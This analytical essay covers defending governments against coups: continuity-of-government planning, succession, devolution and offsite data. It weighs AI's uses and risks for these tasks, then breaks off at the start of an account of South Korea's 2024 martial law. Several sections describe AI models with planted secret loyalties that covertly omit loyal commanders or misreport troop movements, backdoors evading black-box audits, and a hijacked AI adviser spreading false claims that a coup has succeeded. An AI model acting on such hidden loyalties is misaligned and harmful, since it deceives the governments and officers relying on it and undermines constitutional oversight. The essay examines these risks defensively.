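The circular distinguishes three goals. Continuity of operations means one organisation can keep doing its essential work during a disruption. Continuity of government applies to a whole branch, such as the executive, and is supposed to preserve the legal authority of elected officials. Enduring constitutional government is the joint effort of all three branches to preserve the constitution. Enduring constitutional government matters most in a coup, because a plot from inside the executive may leave only the courts and the legislature to determine who lawfully holds power.

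Planning starts with a list of essential functions. An agency's mission essential functions are the duties that its founding law gives it and that it can't put off, even in an emergency. Some must continue without a break because they support the national essential functions, which are the work of leading and sustaining the country in a catastrophe. Each function has a "mission owner", a senior official responsible for it. The owner's staff identify the people, equipment, data and buildings the function needs, then look for anything that could disrupt it.

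Government agencies have four main ways to protect a function. They can spread the work permanently across distant offices, move staff to another site in an emergency, hand the work to a second team elsewhere, or strengthen the existing building. Many agencies combine several of these.

The agency then settles who will be in charge. FEMA requires each order of succession to include at least three positions, listed by job title instead of name so that the order remains valid when someone resigns. The larger departments must also include someone who works far from the head of the organisation. A separate document, the delegation of authority, states what a successor may do, such as commit money or release classified material. It also states when those powers begin and end and whether the successor can pass them on. The agency must tell officials in writing who might take over, which would matter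 a lot if a stranger phoned during a coup and claimed to be the acting minister.

An alternate site should be far enough away to escape the same disaster and, where possible, draw power from a different grid. It must be working within 12 hours and able to support essential functions for at least 30 days. Some sites run around the clock, while others are equipped buildings with no staff until they are needed. Agencies also keep copies of essential records in several places. These include emergency plans and the records that protect people's legal and financial rights, such as payroll and pension files.

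FEMA tells agencies to arrange four methods of communication in a fixed order. An office might try the ordinary telephone network first, then mobile phones, then satellite phones and finally radio. Everyone needs to know the order in advance, because a satellite phone is no use if the person at the other end doesn't have theirs at hand.

Devolution goes further than relocating staff because it transfers authority to a team that already works elsewhere. Nobody has to travel, so the gap in service can be close to zero. An agency can devolve all its functions or only some, and it can split them among several sites. The plan must also explain how authority will return to the original staff.

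An agency's continuity plan can start in two ways. With an active trigger, the White House or the agency's leaders decide to use the plan. With a passive trigger, no leader is available to decide, so staff act when preset conditions occur. The agency then has 12 hours to account for its continuity staff and five days to account for everyone else in the affected area.

The last stage, reconstitution, is the return to normal. Someone has to inspect the building, repair damaged records, replace lost staff and bring functions back in order of priority. FEMA recommends that the person who runs reconstitution have no other continuity duties. The agency then reviews what went wrong and revises the plan.

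Agencies must also hold exercises every year for each function that can't stop, and every two years for their other mission essential functions. They test their contact lists monthly. Few of the coup defences in earlier sections have such a detailed public schedule for checking whether they work.

### What changed in 2025

On 19 January 2025, the last full day of Joe Biden's presidency, the White House revoked five of the eight sections of a 2020 order on continuity. The remaining text referred to a committee set out in a new National Continuity Policy memorandum dated the same day. FEMA wrote its 2024 directive under a 2016 policy, so some of the requirements above may be out of date.

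Two months later, under President Donald Trump, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) started a wider review. It gave the national security adviser 180 days to examine all national continuity policies, including Biden's new memorandum, and recommend what to revise or replace. It also called the government's overlapping lists of essential functions "bureaucratic and complicated" and gave the homeland security secretary a year to propose changes.

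Those deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026, but the results don't seem to be public. The 2024 directive therefore remains a good guide to how the American system works, though the exact rules may have changed.

The order's broader policy was to give states, local governments and individuals a larger role in preparing for emergencies. This could make the country a little harder to take over from the capital, because each governor has an independent legal claim to office. It could also leave poorer states with duties they can't afford.

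### Keeping state records abroad

Estonia and Ukraine have taken the idea of an alternate site further by keeping government data in other countries. Their main fear was Russia.

Estonia runs many public services online and has little territory in which to hide a backup. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to create a "data embassy", servers in a Luxembourg data centre that remain under Estonian control. Luxembourg's officials need permission to enter, as they would at an ordinary embassy. The servers hold copies of important registers, including those for population, land and businesses. If an invader took or destroyed the originals, Estonia could still prove who its citizens were and who owned what.

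Ukraine had much less time. Its law had required many government systems to stay on servers inside the country, but parliament loosened the rules about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Officials then copied data to foreign cloud servers with help from companies including Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon sent rugged storage devices because copying everything over the internet would have been slow.

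Estonia has a treaty and its own equipment, which should make its arrangement harder for a host government or company to disrupt. Ukraine's approach was faster and could handle far more data, but it relied on commercial providers during a war. A country that starts early can set up both kinds of arrangement.

These arrangements are less useful against a coup. Plotters inside a ministry may already have the passwords to the foreign copy, and could lock the lawful government out. A government could reduce that risk by giving some of the access keys to trusted officials abroad, such as an ambassador, although those officials could also side with the plotters.

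The host country would also have to decide which government owned the data. British courts faced a similar question over Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England, when two rival boards each claimed to represent Venezuela's central bank. That case took years, but a government fighting a coup needs its payroll data within days.

### Where AI could help

AI could help find hidden dependencies in government systems such as payroll. Suppose a ministry pays its soldiers from a main office and has a backup office 200 kilometres away. Using a model to analyse the contracts, network diagrams and duty lists could show that both offices use the same login server. It might also show that the only two people who can approve a payment work on the same floor. Either problem could stop soldiers' pay during a coup, when a lawful government would have a strong need to keep its troops content.

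People can find these problems without AI, but the work is slow and the documents belong to different departments. A model's map would still miss anything nobody wrote down. If a clerk restarts the payment system by hand every Monday, the ministry will probably find out only when the clerk is away or during a realistic exercise.

AI is well suited to checking succession lists because much of the work is mechanical, such as confirming that each list has three positions, that the posts are filled, and that one successor works far from the capital. A simple database can do this if the records are tidy. Language models are more useful when the rules are spread across laws, orders and old memos, or when an acting official may have no legal right to succeed. A model could at least find such a case, though a lawyer would need to settle it.

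A small risk in one agency can become a serious one across a government. If one in five senior posts is vacant or held by someone who can't lawfully take over, and these gaps occur independently, the chance that a succession list of three posts contains no usable successor is less than 1 per cent. Across 24 agencies with such lists, the chance that at least one has no usable successor is about 18 per cent. The risk could be much higher after an election or a purge, because many posts become vacant together.

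AI could also write more varied exercises, as it could for a counter-coup staff. Agencies tend to rehearse familiar emergencies, and staff can learn to pass a flood exercise without learning much about continuity. A model could write an exercise in which two people claim to be the acting president. Experts would have to check the legal details, since a mistake could train hundreds of people to obey the wrong person.

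Keeping plans current is probably the easiest task to start with. When an agency moves a data centre, software can search for every plan that mentions the old address and draft the corrections. But it should never change an order of succession by itself. FEMA requires an agency's head or deputy to approve and sign its continuity plan, and it would be sensible for that person to review the software's changes before signing.

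Any tool that depends on an internet connection could fail during an emergency, when staff most need it. A government can use AI to prepare plans in advance and store them on paper and on offline computers at each site. If it also wants AI help during the emergency, it needs a model that can run on site without an outside service.

### What governments have tried

The closest documented American trial concerns local disaster planning. FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* describes a test of generative AI, software that can write text, for drafting hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will reduce damage from floods, storms and other dangers. Local governments need an approved plan to qualify for certain FEMA grants, which totaled more than $3 billion in the 2023 financial year. Faster drafting could therefore help towns with few staff.

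FEMA chose communities at different stages of planning in two of its regions. The communities received training and used AI tools with public FEMA documents and existing plans, and people checked the results. The aim was to spend less time drafting and more time consulting residents and choosing projects.

The early results provide little evidence about the quality of the plans. FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, called all three of its AI pilots successful. But FEMA's pilot still seemed to be preliminary. The main lesson from it was that users needed to understand AI and give feedback before an agency could build it into existing work. It is unclear what happened to the pilot after that.

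A hazard plan is also much easier to share with an AI company than a continuity plan is. The pilot used public documents, and a town has good reason to publish its flood defences. A national continuity plan can contain the location of a successor, the weak points of a communications network and the phone numbers of people who may have to run the country.

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support disaster work in the United States. About 53 per cent were for disaster response, 36 per cent for recovery, and only 12 per cent for preparedness, the category closest to continuity planning. Two-thirds of the preparedness products were general tools that might be useful, with no evidence that anyone had used them in emergency management.

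The market has other weaknesses that matter for continuity. Most products stop working when the connection fails, and one in five needs another product to function. Few tools help several organisations coordinate. Jensen and colleagues also found that most state and local emergency offices were in the earliest stages of adopting AI. They studied what companies offered rather than how well the products performed, and they list the usefulness of large language models for these tasks among the open research questions.

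Official interest in AI is growing. In May 2026, a council reviewing FEMA recommended more use of predictive analytics, image analysis and automated data processing, according to StateScoop's *Aspen Digital initiative aims to bring practical AI tools to emergency management*. Those tools would help emergency managers follow a changing disaster, but they would do little to establish who is president.

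Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, more than twice the 1,757 listed the year before. None of the publicly documented examples discussed here involves continuity of government, and there seems to be no published trial of AI for that purpose. Governments may be using it in secret, since they have good reasons not to describe their emergency systems, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it works.

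### Why a lawful successor makes a coup harder

Matthews found that coups succeed more often when plotters capture the leader. One reason may be that the capture leaves other officials with nobody to obey. If the president has vanished and his ministers are silent, a general who wants to resist has to act on his own authority and hope others do the same.

A clear order of succession gives a commander a better option. He can obey the vice-president, knowing that other commanders can read the same law. In Singh's account of coups, this shared knowledge matters as much as the law itself. The government told every commander whom to follow before the coup began, so the plotters can't erase that knowledge by seizing a television station.

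A lawful successor also helps officials outside the army resist a coup. A central bank governor can refuse to release money to the plotters, an ambassador can keep speaking for the elected government, and a police chief can say that he already has orders. They may be brave enough to do this without a successor, but it is easier when someone has the authority to support them.

Spain improvised something like this in 1981. With the cabinet trapped in parliament, the king had junior ministers and senior civil servants form a temporary government under Francisco Laína, the director of state security. The king's calls to the generals probably did more to stop the coup, but the temporary government gave police and provincial governors a civilian authority to answer to through the night.

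Boris Yeltsin made a more deliberate arrangement during the Soviet coup of August 1991. He was the elected president of Russia, then one of the Soviet republics, and was inside a parliament building that soldiers might storm. He sent a team under a deputy prime minister, Oleg Lobov, to prepare a reserve government near Sverdlovsk, about 1,400 kilometres from Moscow. His foreign minister left for Paris with authority to form a government in exile if the governments in Moscow and Sverdlovsk both failed. This is close to what FEMA now calls devolution. The coup collapsed before anyone needed the reserve government, so it is hard to say how much it contributed.

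Legal authority doesn't help much if no armed force accepts it. After soldiers detained President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger in July 2023, his foreign minister, Hassoumi Massaoudou, declared himself acting head of government because the prime minister was abroad, and called on people to resist. The army command backed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash within the forces. The officers had already decided which side other officers were likely to join.

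Even then, continuity can create problems for the leaders of a successful coup. Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021, but the ambassador appointed by the elected government kept the country's seat at the United Nations for years. This denied the junta some recognition but didn't remove it from power.

The leaders who most need a prepared successor are often the least willing to have one. Hosni Mubarak ruled Egypt for almost 30 years without a vice-president and appointed one only in January 2011, days before protests forced him out.

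The argument for continuity planning of this kind is strong because it follows from what plotters try to do, but nobody seems to have measured how much such planning reduces a coup's chance of success. AI could increase the benefit by making sure that the successor is qualified, reachable and prepared, but it can't provide soldiers who are willing to obey that person.

### When the plotters know the plan

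American continuity rules grew out of the threat of attack and disaster. An earlier presidential directive, as described by the Congressional Research Service (2007), listed the dangers as natural events, accidents, and technological or attack-related emergencies. FEMA's 2024 examples of reasons to activate a continuity plan include storms, power failures, cyber incidents, hostile states and missing staff, but not a coup.

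Despite the omission, the plans could still help in a coup, which could block access to a building or leave staff missing. FEMA also tells agencies to protect their plans from hostile people. But an enemy who has to discover the backup site poses a very different threat from a deputy minister who visited it in last year's exercise.

Good continuity planning also spreads knowledge. For each alternate site, FEMA requires agencies to prepare a packet containing leaders' telephone numbers, the locations of essential records, instructions for accessing them and a copy of the continuity plan. The packet would be as useful to a plotter as to an official responding to an earthquake. If the agency restricts it to three people, however, it may be useless when those three are trapped by the earthquake.

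Suppose a country has five lawful successors, and plotters have a 40 per cent chance of capturing each one. If the captures are independent, the chance of losing all five is only about 1 per cent (0.4⁵). One leak could make that chance much higher if it exposed several successors at once, because the captures would no longer be independent.

Now suppose the plotters also have a 20 per cent chance of obtaining a schedule that shows where all five will be, which would let them capture everyone. The chance of losing all five becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4⁵, or about 21 per cent, nearly all of it due to the leak.

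| Arrangement | Chance of losing every successor |
|---|---|
| Five successors, no leak | 1% |
| Five successors, 20% chance of a leak | 21% |
| Ten successors, 20% chance of a leak | 20% |
| Five successors, 10% chance of a leak | 11% |
| Five successors, one missing from the schedule, 20% chance of a leak | 9% |

Doubling the number of successors barely helps, because the same leak exposes them all. Keeping one successor's location off the schedule helps much more. The leak then reveals where the other four are, but the plotters still have only a 40 per cent chance of finding the fifth.

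An AI planning tool could improve this result or make it worse. It might detect that all five successors plan to attend the same funeral and suggest that one stay away. But it needs their diaries, and a system that holds every diary is an attractive target for plotters with access. Suppose that, when there is no leak, the tool cuts each successor's chance of capture from 40 to 30 per cent, but that it also raises the chance of a leak from 20 to 25 per cent. The chance of losing all five then rises from 21 to 25 per cent.

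The order of succession should be public so that every commander knows whom to obey, but the successors' locations should be secret, and no single person or system should hold all of them. A tool can check for dangerous overlaps in location without keeping a permanent record of where everyone will sleep. For example, each office could report only whether its official will be in the capital. This gives planners less information, but probably enough to warn them when too many successors are in one city.

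### Two claims to the same office

Plotters can also claim to be carrying out the succession plan. On 19 August 1991, while plotters held Mikhail Gorbachev prisoner at his holiday home in Crimea, one of them, the Soviet vice-president Gennady Yanayev, falsely announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. The constitution gave the vice-president the president's powers in such a case, so Yanayev said he was taking over.

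In June 2009, Honduran soldiers put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica, and Congress then swore in its own leader, Roberto Micheletti, as next in line. Micheletti's supporters described this as a constitutional succession, but most foreign governments called Zelaya's removal a coup.

A list of successors can't resolve such disputes, because it shows who comes next but not whether the leader has lost office. A passive trigger has the same problem. If staff at a distant site lose contact with the capital, the cause could be a cyberattack, a storm or a plotter who has ordered everyone to stop answering. Taking over at once is sensible after an attack, but in a coup it might transfer authority to a team that supports the plotters. Waiting for confirmation reduces that danger but slows devolution.

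The best protection is to have someone other than the successor confirm the vacancy. In France, the Constitutional Council must find that the president is unable to serve before the president of the Senate takes over temporarily. In the United States, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to do the job. If the president contests this, the vice-president prevails only if two-thirds of each house of Congress agrees within 21 days. These procedures also make it harder for a leader or deputy to use an emergency as an excuse to keep power unlawfully.

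Such procedures are slow, and soldiers can surround a court or keep legislators from meeting. A continuity plan for a coup would therefore need more than one way to reach judges and legislative leaders, and an agreed method for them to confirm or reject a claim if they can't gather in person. Devolution plans could require a message from the judges or legislative leaders, as well as silence from the president's office, before the distant team uses its most dangerous powers. The team could still pay pensions and keep hospitals open while it waited.

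AI could compare the succession rules with the emergency plans beforehand and find cases where nobody has clear authority to decide. It could also draft the questions that officials should ask when someone claims that the president is ill. But during a crisis, each side could ask a model for a persuasive legal opinion and receive one within minutes. Yanayev cited an article of the Soviet constitution when he took over as acting president in 1991, but his claim that Gorbachev was too ill to govern was false.

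## Plotters and suppliers with access to the government's tools

Yanayev was one of several senior officials behind the August 1991 coup, along with the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. If the Soviet government had owned an AI tool for planning its response to a coup, these men would have been among those in charge of it.

Plotters against a government can use AI too. Many of them work for the government and can use its tools, and the others can get a capable model elsewhere. The company that supplies the government's model can also influence what the model does.

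### Plotters who already have accounts

Coups come from inside the state partly by definition, but Albrecht and colleagues found that high rank also helps them succeed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says very senior officers lead most military coups because they already have the authority to give the orders. His claim may be too strong, since young soldiers led the August 2026 attempt in Niger.

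Rank probably also determines what a plotter could get from the government's planning tool. A service chief's account might give access to the whole response plan, the contact list and the results of the last exercise, while a captain's might show only his own unit's part. Neither would have to break into anything, and a deputy chief of staff who looks up the guard roster would seem to be doing his job.

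The risk that a plotter can read the plan depends heavily on how many officials have access. Suppose 200 officials can open the whole plan, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of joining a plot over the next few years. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one joins is 63 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). With 20 officials, it is about 10 per cent. Because plotters recruit friends and colleagues, the chance that any account holder is a plotter would be lower than these figures, but a plot that included one would often include several.

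There seems to be no public record of plotters using a government's AI planning tool. The nearest precedent is Turkey in 2016, when plotters sent illegal orders through the army's own message system.

### Models that anyone can use

Plotters without an account can use an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

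Such a short lag may matter less than the time a government takes to buy software. If a ministry picks the best model on the market and takes a year to approve it, a plotter who downloads the newest open model at the end of that year will have one about nine months more advanced.

But these estimates come from general tests of ability, and nobody has tested the models on planning a coup. The largest open models need expensive servers, and the ones that fit on a laptop are weaker. A downloaded model also lacks current information, such as who is on duty at the palace tonight. The government's records are probably a bigger advantage than its model, so an insider's login would help plotters more than a slightly better chatbot.

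### Three ways to divide the tools

The government's position depends on who has a capable tool and who has the records to use with it.

| Who has a capable tool | Effect on the government | Effect on the plotters |
|---|---|---|
| Only the government | Finds gaps and keeps its plans current | Must rely on human planners, who may inform on them |
| Both sides | Keeps its advantage in records and rehearsal | Need fewer human planners, but work from guesses |
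| A faction inside the state has the best version | Relies on a weaker tool, or on advice that the faction can alter | Have a better tool and the government's own records |

While open models are three months behind, a government is unlikely to be the only side with a capable tool, but it could be the only one whose tool is connected to the duty rosters. That connection is much of what makes such a tool useful.

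A faction plotting inside the state would use the government's advantage in rehearsal against it. The plotters would attend the rehearsals, learn how the staff respond to a missing president, and see which weaknesses the staff had decided to fix later.

### When a few people have the best model

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few company executives or senior officials could gain exclusive access to AI that helps them take power. They mean AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, which they said in April 2025 was far beyond existing systems. Models have since become much better at hacking, but there is no comparable public evidence that they have improved at political strategy.

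They expect access to narrow in two ways. The number of companies at the frontier may fall, because the cost of developing a leading model grows about 2.5-fold each year and governments may merge projects for security reasons. A company that automated its own research could also pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years at the recent pace. Open models' present three-month lag would then amount to more than two years of progress at the recent pace.

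Access may also narrow inside each company. Staff already use new models before the public does. Anthropic, for instance, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. With a similar delay today, an insider at the leading company would be about six months ahead of someone using the best open model. As models become more dangerous, a company may restrict what its employees can use, and its chief executive may demand an exemption. Researchers who might have objected could lose their access, or their jobs, once AI does their work.

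In one of the report's scenarios, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers with clearance for the most advanced hacking tools use them to take over the adviser, then use it to tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This is a modern version of seizing the radio station, and it fits Singh's theory well. But the false message would be easier to disbelieve than the scenario suggests. An officer who reads that the whole army has joined can call a friend to check, and in July 1944 most German officers who heard such a claim from the plotters doubted it.

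Davidson and colleagues list several objections to their forecast that AI development will become more concentrated. Four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. Thieves may copy a leading model, and rising profits may attract new developers. Davidson and colleagues judged these objections weaker than the pressures towards concentration, but open models were only a short way behind the leading ones in late 2026, which supports the objections. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the comparison covers only models that companies have released.

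Another objection is that even excellent advice might not change the result of a coup, because a plotter may learn more about what other officers expect by talking to them than from any model. Davidson's case is stronger when a leader gradually removes the checks on his power. In the interview he says that having powerful AI while denying it to opponents could give one side a big advantage in such manoeuvring, which can last for years.

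### Loyalties hidden inside a model

A model has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users while covertly working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to be responsible, though an employee, an official or a foreign government could be too. The executive would have the company's internal AI systems build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and the government would eventually buy a model that has it.

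This argument depends on two large assumptions, that AI would do most of the work of building new AI with few people watching, and that outside auditors would have weaker tools than the company or too little access. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that developers could train models to deceive, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Planting a loyalty in a model also took a lot of technical work, which coworkers would probably have noticed.

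Davidson suggests on AXRP that controlling 10 per cent of AI systems could be enough for a faction if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Human armies have stood aside in this way, as in 1967, when 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, while the rest of the army stayed out of it. But a government can decide in advance what its systems should do in a crisis, and it does not have to choose inaction. A system that picks a side by its own judgement could also be dangerous.

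Automated forces are the extreme example, but a secret loyalty could also do harm in an ordinary planning tool. The tool might leave one commander loyal to the government off a contact list, or describe a threatening troop movement as routine. The omission would be hard to recognise as deliberate, because honest models often leave things out too, as the *MA-Bench* tests found. A government could have a second company's model check the first one's work and investigate the differences, which would also catch many innocent mistakes.

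A model's hidden loyalty is hard to detect from the outside. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who could only question a model missed planted loyalties unless they knew whom the model served, and often even then. Checking the training data worked better.

The models in that study were small, and their loyalties appeared only in narrow circumstances. The flexible loyalty that worries Davidson and colleagues would affect more of a model's behaviour, giving auditors more chances to notice it. But a more capable model might also be better at hiding it. Davidson and colleagues think detection could remain possible, because auditors can test a model on a huge range of inputs, study its internal activity and inspect its training data. A government that buys a finished model can usually do only some of this, so it would be wise to ask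 the supplier to let independent auditors see the training data before anyone connects the model to a coup-response plan.

### A system worth stealing

Governments usually keep succession lists, guard rosters and response plans in different offices. An AI planning tool is most useful to staff when it can read all of them, because many of the worst problems lie in how the plans fit together, but that access also makes the tool more valuable to a thief.

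When staff use an AI tool to find weaknesses in the government's plans, the tool's findings may be the most dangerous documents in the system. A plotter who stole the plans once had to read thousands of pages to work out where they were weak. The findings already list the weaknesses, perhaps ranked by how urgently they need fixing.

Someone could also corrupt the system, which may be worse than theft because the staff would keep trusting it. A wrong telephone number next to a deputy's name could leave a loyal commander waiting for orders that never come. A false report among the files the model reads could have a similar effect without anyone touching the plan, so those files need protection too. Plotters could also shut the system down on the night of the coup.

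Ordinary tests detect only some kinds of attack. If staff ring every number on a contact list each month, as FEMA requires for its continuity contacts, they will probably find a number that someone has changed, but the calls won't show whether someone has copied the list.

### What protection costs in speed

There is little public guidance on securing AI tools for emergency planning. The closest framework concerns AI companies' use of their own models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommends that companies give staff access according to need, create a board and a separate team to oversee internal use, and share information about their systems with selected staff and government agencies. It draws on industries where rules already restrict access, such as those handling dangerous biological agents. The proposals also seem sensible for a defence ministry, but they were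 not designed for emergencies in which staff may have half an hour to save a government.

Restricting access is the simplest protection. Cutting the number of full accounts from 200 to 20 greatly lowers the chance that a plotter has one, as the earlier calculation shows. But it might leave the night duty officer, who will probably hear of a coup first, unable to open the plan.

Dividing information among offices limits the damage any one person can do. The guard's planners could see only the guard's roster, and the succession office only the list of successors. But the tool could then no longer detect when two plans rely on the same battalion. One compromise is to run it on all the plans together on an isolated machine for a few hours, with two officials present, and then delete the combined files. The officials would keep only the list of clashes and send each office its own part.

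A government can also require two people to approve any change to the plan. Suppose each approver has a 70 per cent chance of being reachable in the first half-hour of a coup. If the rules name two particular people, the chance of reaching both is 49 per cent. The chance of reaching enough approvers rises to 97 per cent if any two of five will do. Requiring two approvals prevents one person from changing the plan alone, but it doesn't stop someone who is allowed to read the plan from telling the plotters what it contains.

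Logs of who opened which file, and what they asked the tool, can help with that problem. If 20 people each ask 50 questions a day, an inspector would need software to sort the 1,000 new entries. Many innocent entries will look alarming, since the staff's job is to ask how a coup could succeed. Like the screening of officers, logs are therefore better for checking a named suspect than for finding an unknown one. The government should keep a copy outside the ministry, perhaps with a court or an inspector, because the plotters may run the office that reads the logs. The logs also cover only the government's own system, so they can't show what an official does with an open model at home.

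Logs may deter a cautious official from looking around in the government's systems in the months before a coup. They probably deter nobody during the coup itself, since plotters won't be investigated if they win and will face far worse charges if they lose.

Independent review is the slowest protection because outside experts might take weeks to test a new version of the model. That delay is acceptable when the existing model already works, but three weeks would be far too long to wait for a corrected telephone number. Reviewers could therefore examine new models and rule changes in advance, and routine updates afterwards.

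Most of these delays do little harm if they fall before a coup. In the first hour, each commander needs only a page or two with names, numbers and a way to check an order, which can be kept in a sealed envelope and read without a password. The government would lose some live help from AI during the attempt, but this loss probably matters little when commanders' hesitation takes more time than the staff's planning.

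### When the supplier becomes the threat

A supplier can shape the AI model it sells to a government. Passwords and logs that can restrict the government's own staff can't prevent this. In 2026 two American courts considered whether that influence makes a company a security risk.

Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to US defence agencies under terms that banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. On 3 March the secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the department soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

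The department's reasoning resembled the fears about secret loyalties. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an internal memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be operating a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".

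Judge Rita Lin found no evidence to support the fear that Anthropic could control Claude remotely. Once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. On 27 August Lin ruled the designation unlawful. She held that it didn't meet the terms of the procurement law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it.

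Hegseth had also used a second law, from 2018, and challenges under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted a subtler version of the department's fear, which is that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department can't keep using an old one forever. The majority said it had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but it held that the 2018 law, which covers manipulation by "any person", doesn't require a bad motive.

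The ruling depended largely on how the judges defined a few verbs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, openly enforcing a contract's limits on a product can count as a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

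The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because they apply different laws. The appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely.

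Thayer (2026) makes a reasonable argument for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty could matter during a coup if a model refused to discuss arresting a general. But the models that might replace Claude are also unpredictable. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and the description applies equally to those models. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing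 on Pentagon Label* (2026). Limits set by a supplier might also restrain a leader who wanted to use the tools against the constitution.

A supplier's influence over a government's coup-proofing tool depends on how it provides the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers could cut off the service during a coup. If it hands over a fixed copy instead, it can't do that, but it still influences every later version. A government can lower the risk from later versions by keeping a tested older one in reserve and buying from at least two suppliers.

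A fixed copy on government machines creates a different problem. According to Lin's order, Anthropic can't see the department's requests to Claude. A defence ministry would want that privacy, but it also means the company couldn't notice if a group of officers used the model to plan a coup, and only the ministry's own staff could raise the alarm.

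## When the incumbent is the one seizing power

If the president is planning to seize power in a self-coup, the ministry's staff may see nothing to report, because he has the right to read the response plan, ask where the guard will be and order changes. This gives him an advantage that few military plotters have. An undecided officer who keeps following normal orders also helps him break the law, whereas in an ordinary coup that officer would be helping the government.

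### How protecting a leader can endanger a constitution

While a leader obeys the law, guarding him and guarding the constitution are mostly the same job. They become different jobs when he loses an election, parliament ends his emergency powers, or a judge orders his arrest. The constitution then requires him to give way, but a force whose only task is to keep him in office may prevent this.

One job of South Korea's military counter-intelligence service is to watch the army for plots. General Chun Doo-hwan was running the service's predecessor when he took control of the army in December 1979, and became president the following year. In December 2024 the service's commander tried to find politicians the defence minister wanted arrested.

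Civilian control of the armed forces doesn't remove this danger, because a civilian may be the one seizing power. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Brooks (2025) argues that focusing narrowly on relations between soldiers and civilians can hide other threats to democracy. Early in his second term, President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. Brooks concludes that civilians were firmly in control of the American military, but she does not find this reassuring.

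Governments often have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Davidson and colleagues point out that cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers fully, and selectively, against opponents. They also worry that AI loyal to the leader could replace officials who might refuse an order, especially in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

### South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024

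President Yoon Suk Yeol fought an opposition majority in the National Assembly throughout his term. It had introduced 22 motions to impeach his officials and was cutting his budget. He may have tried to create an emergency before declaring martial law. In December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years in prison over drone flights into North Korea. According to Yonhap's *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), the flights were meant to provoke the North and provide a pretext for martial law.

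On the evening of 3 December 2024, Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office. The law required the cabinet to discuss any declaration of martial law, but several have testified that he simply told them his decision, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. At 10:27 p.m. he declared martial law on television, saying he was defending the country from North Korean communist forces.

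Yoon had the defence minister send troops to the Assembly and the election commission, and the police chief closed off the Assembly grounds. At 11:28 p.m. the military announced media controls and a ban on political activity, according to Rising and Kim's *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (2024).

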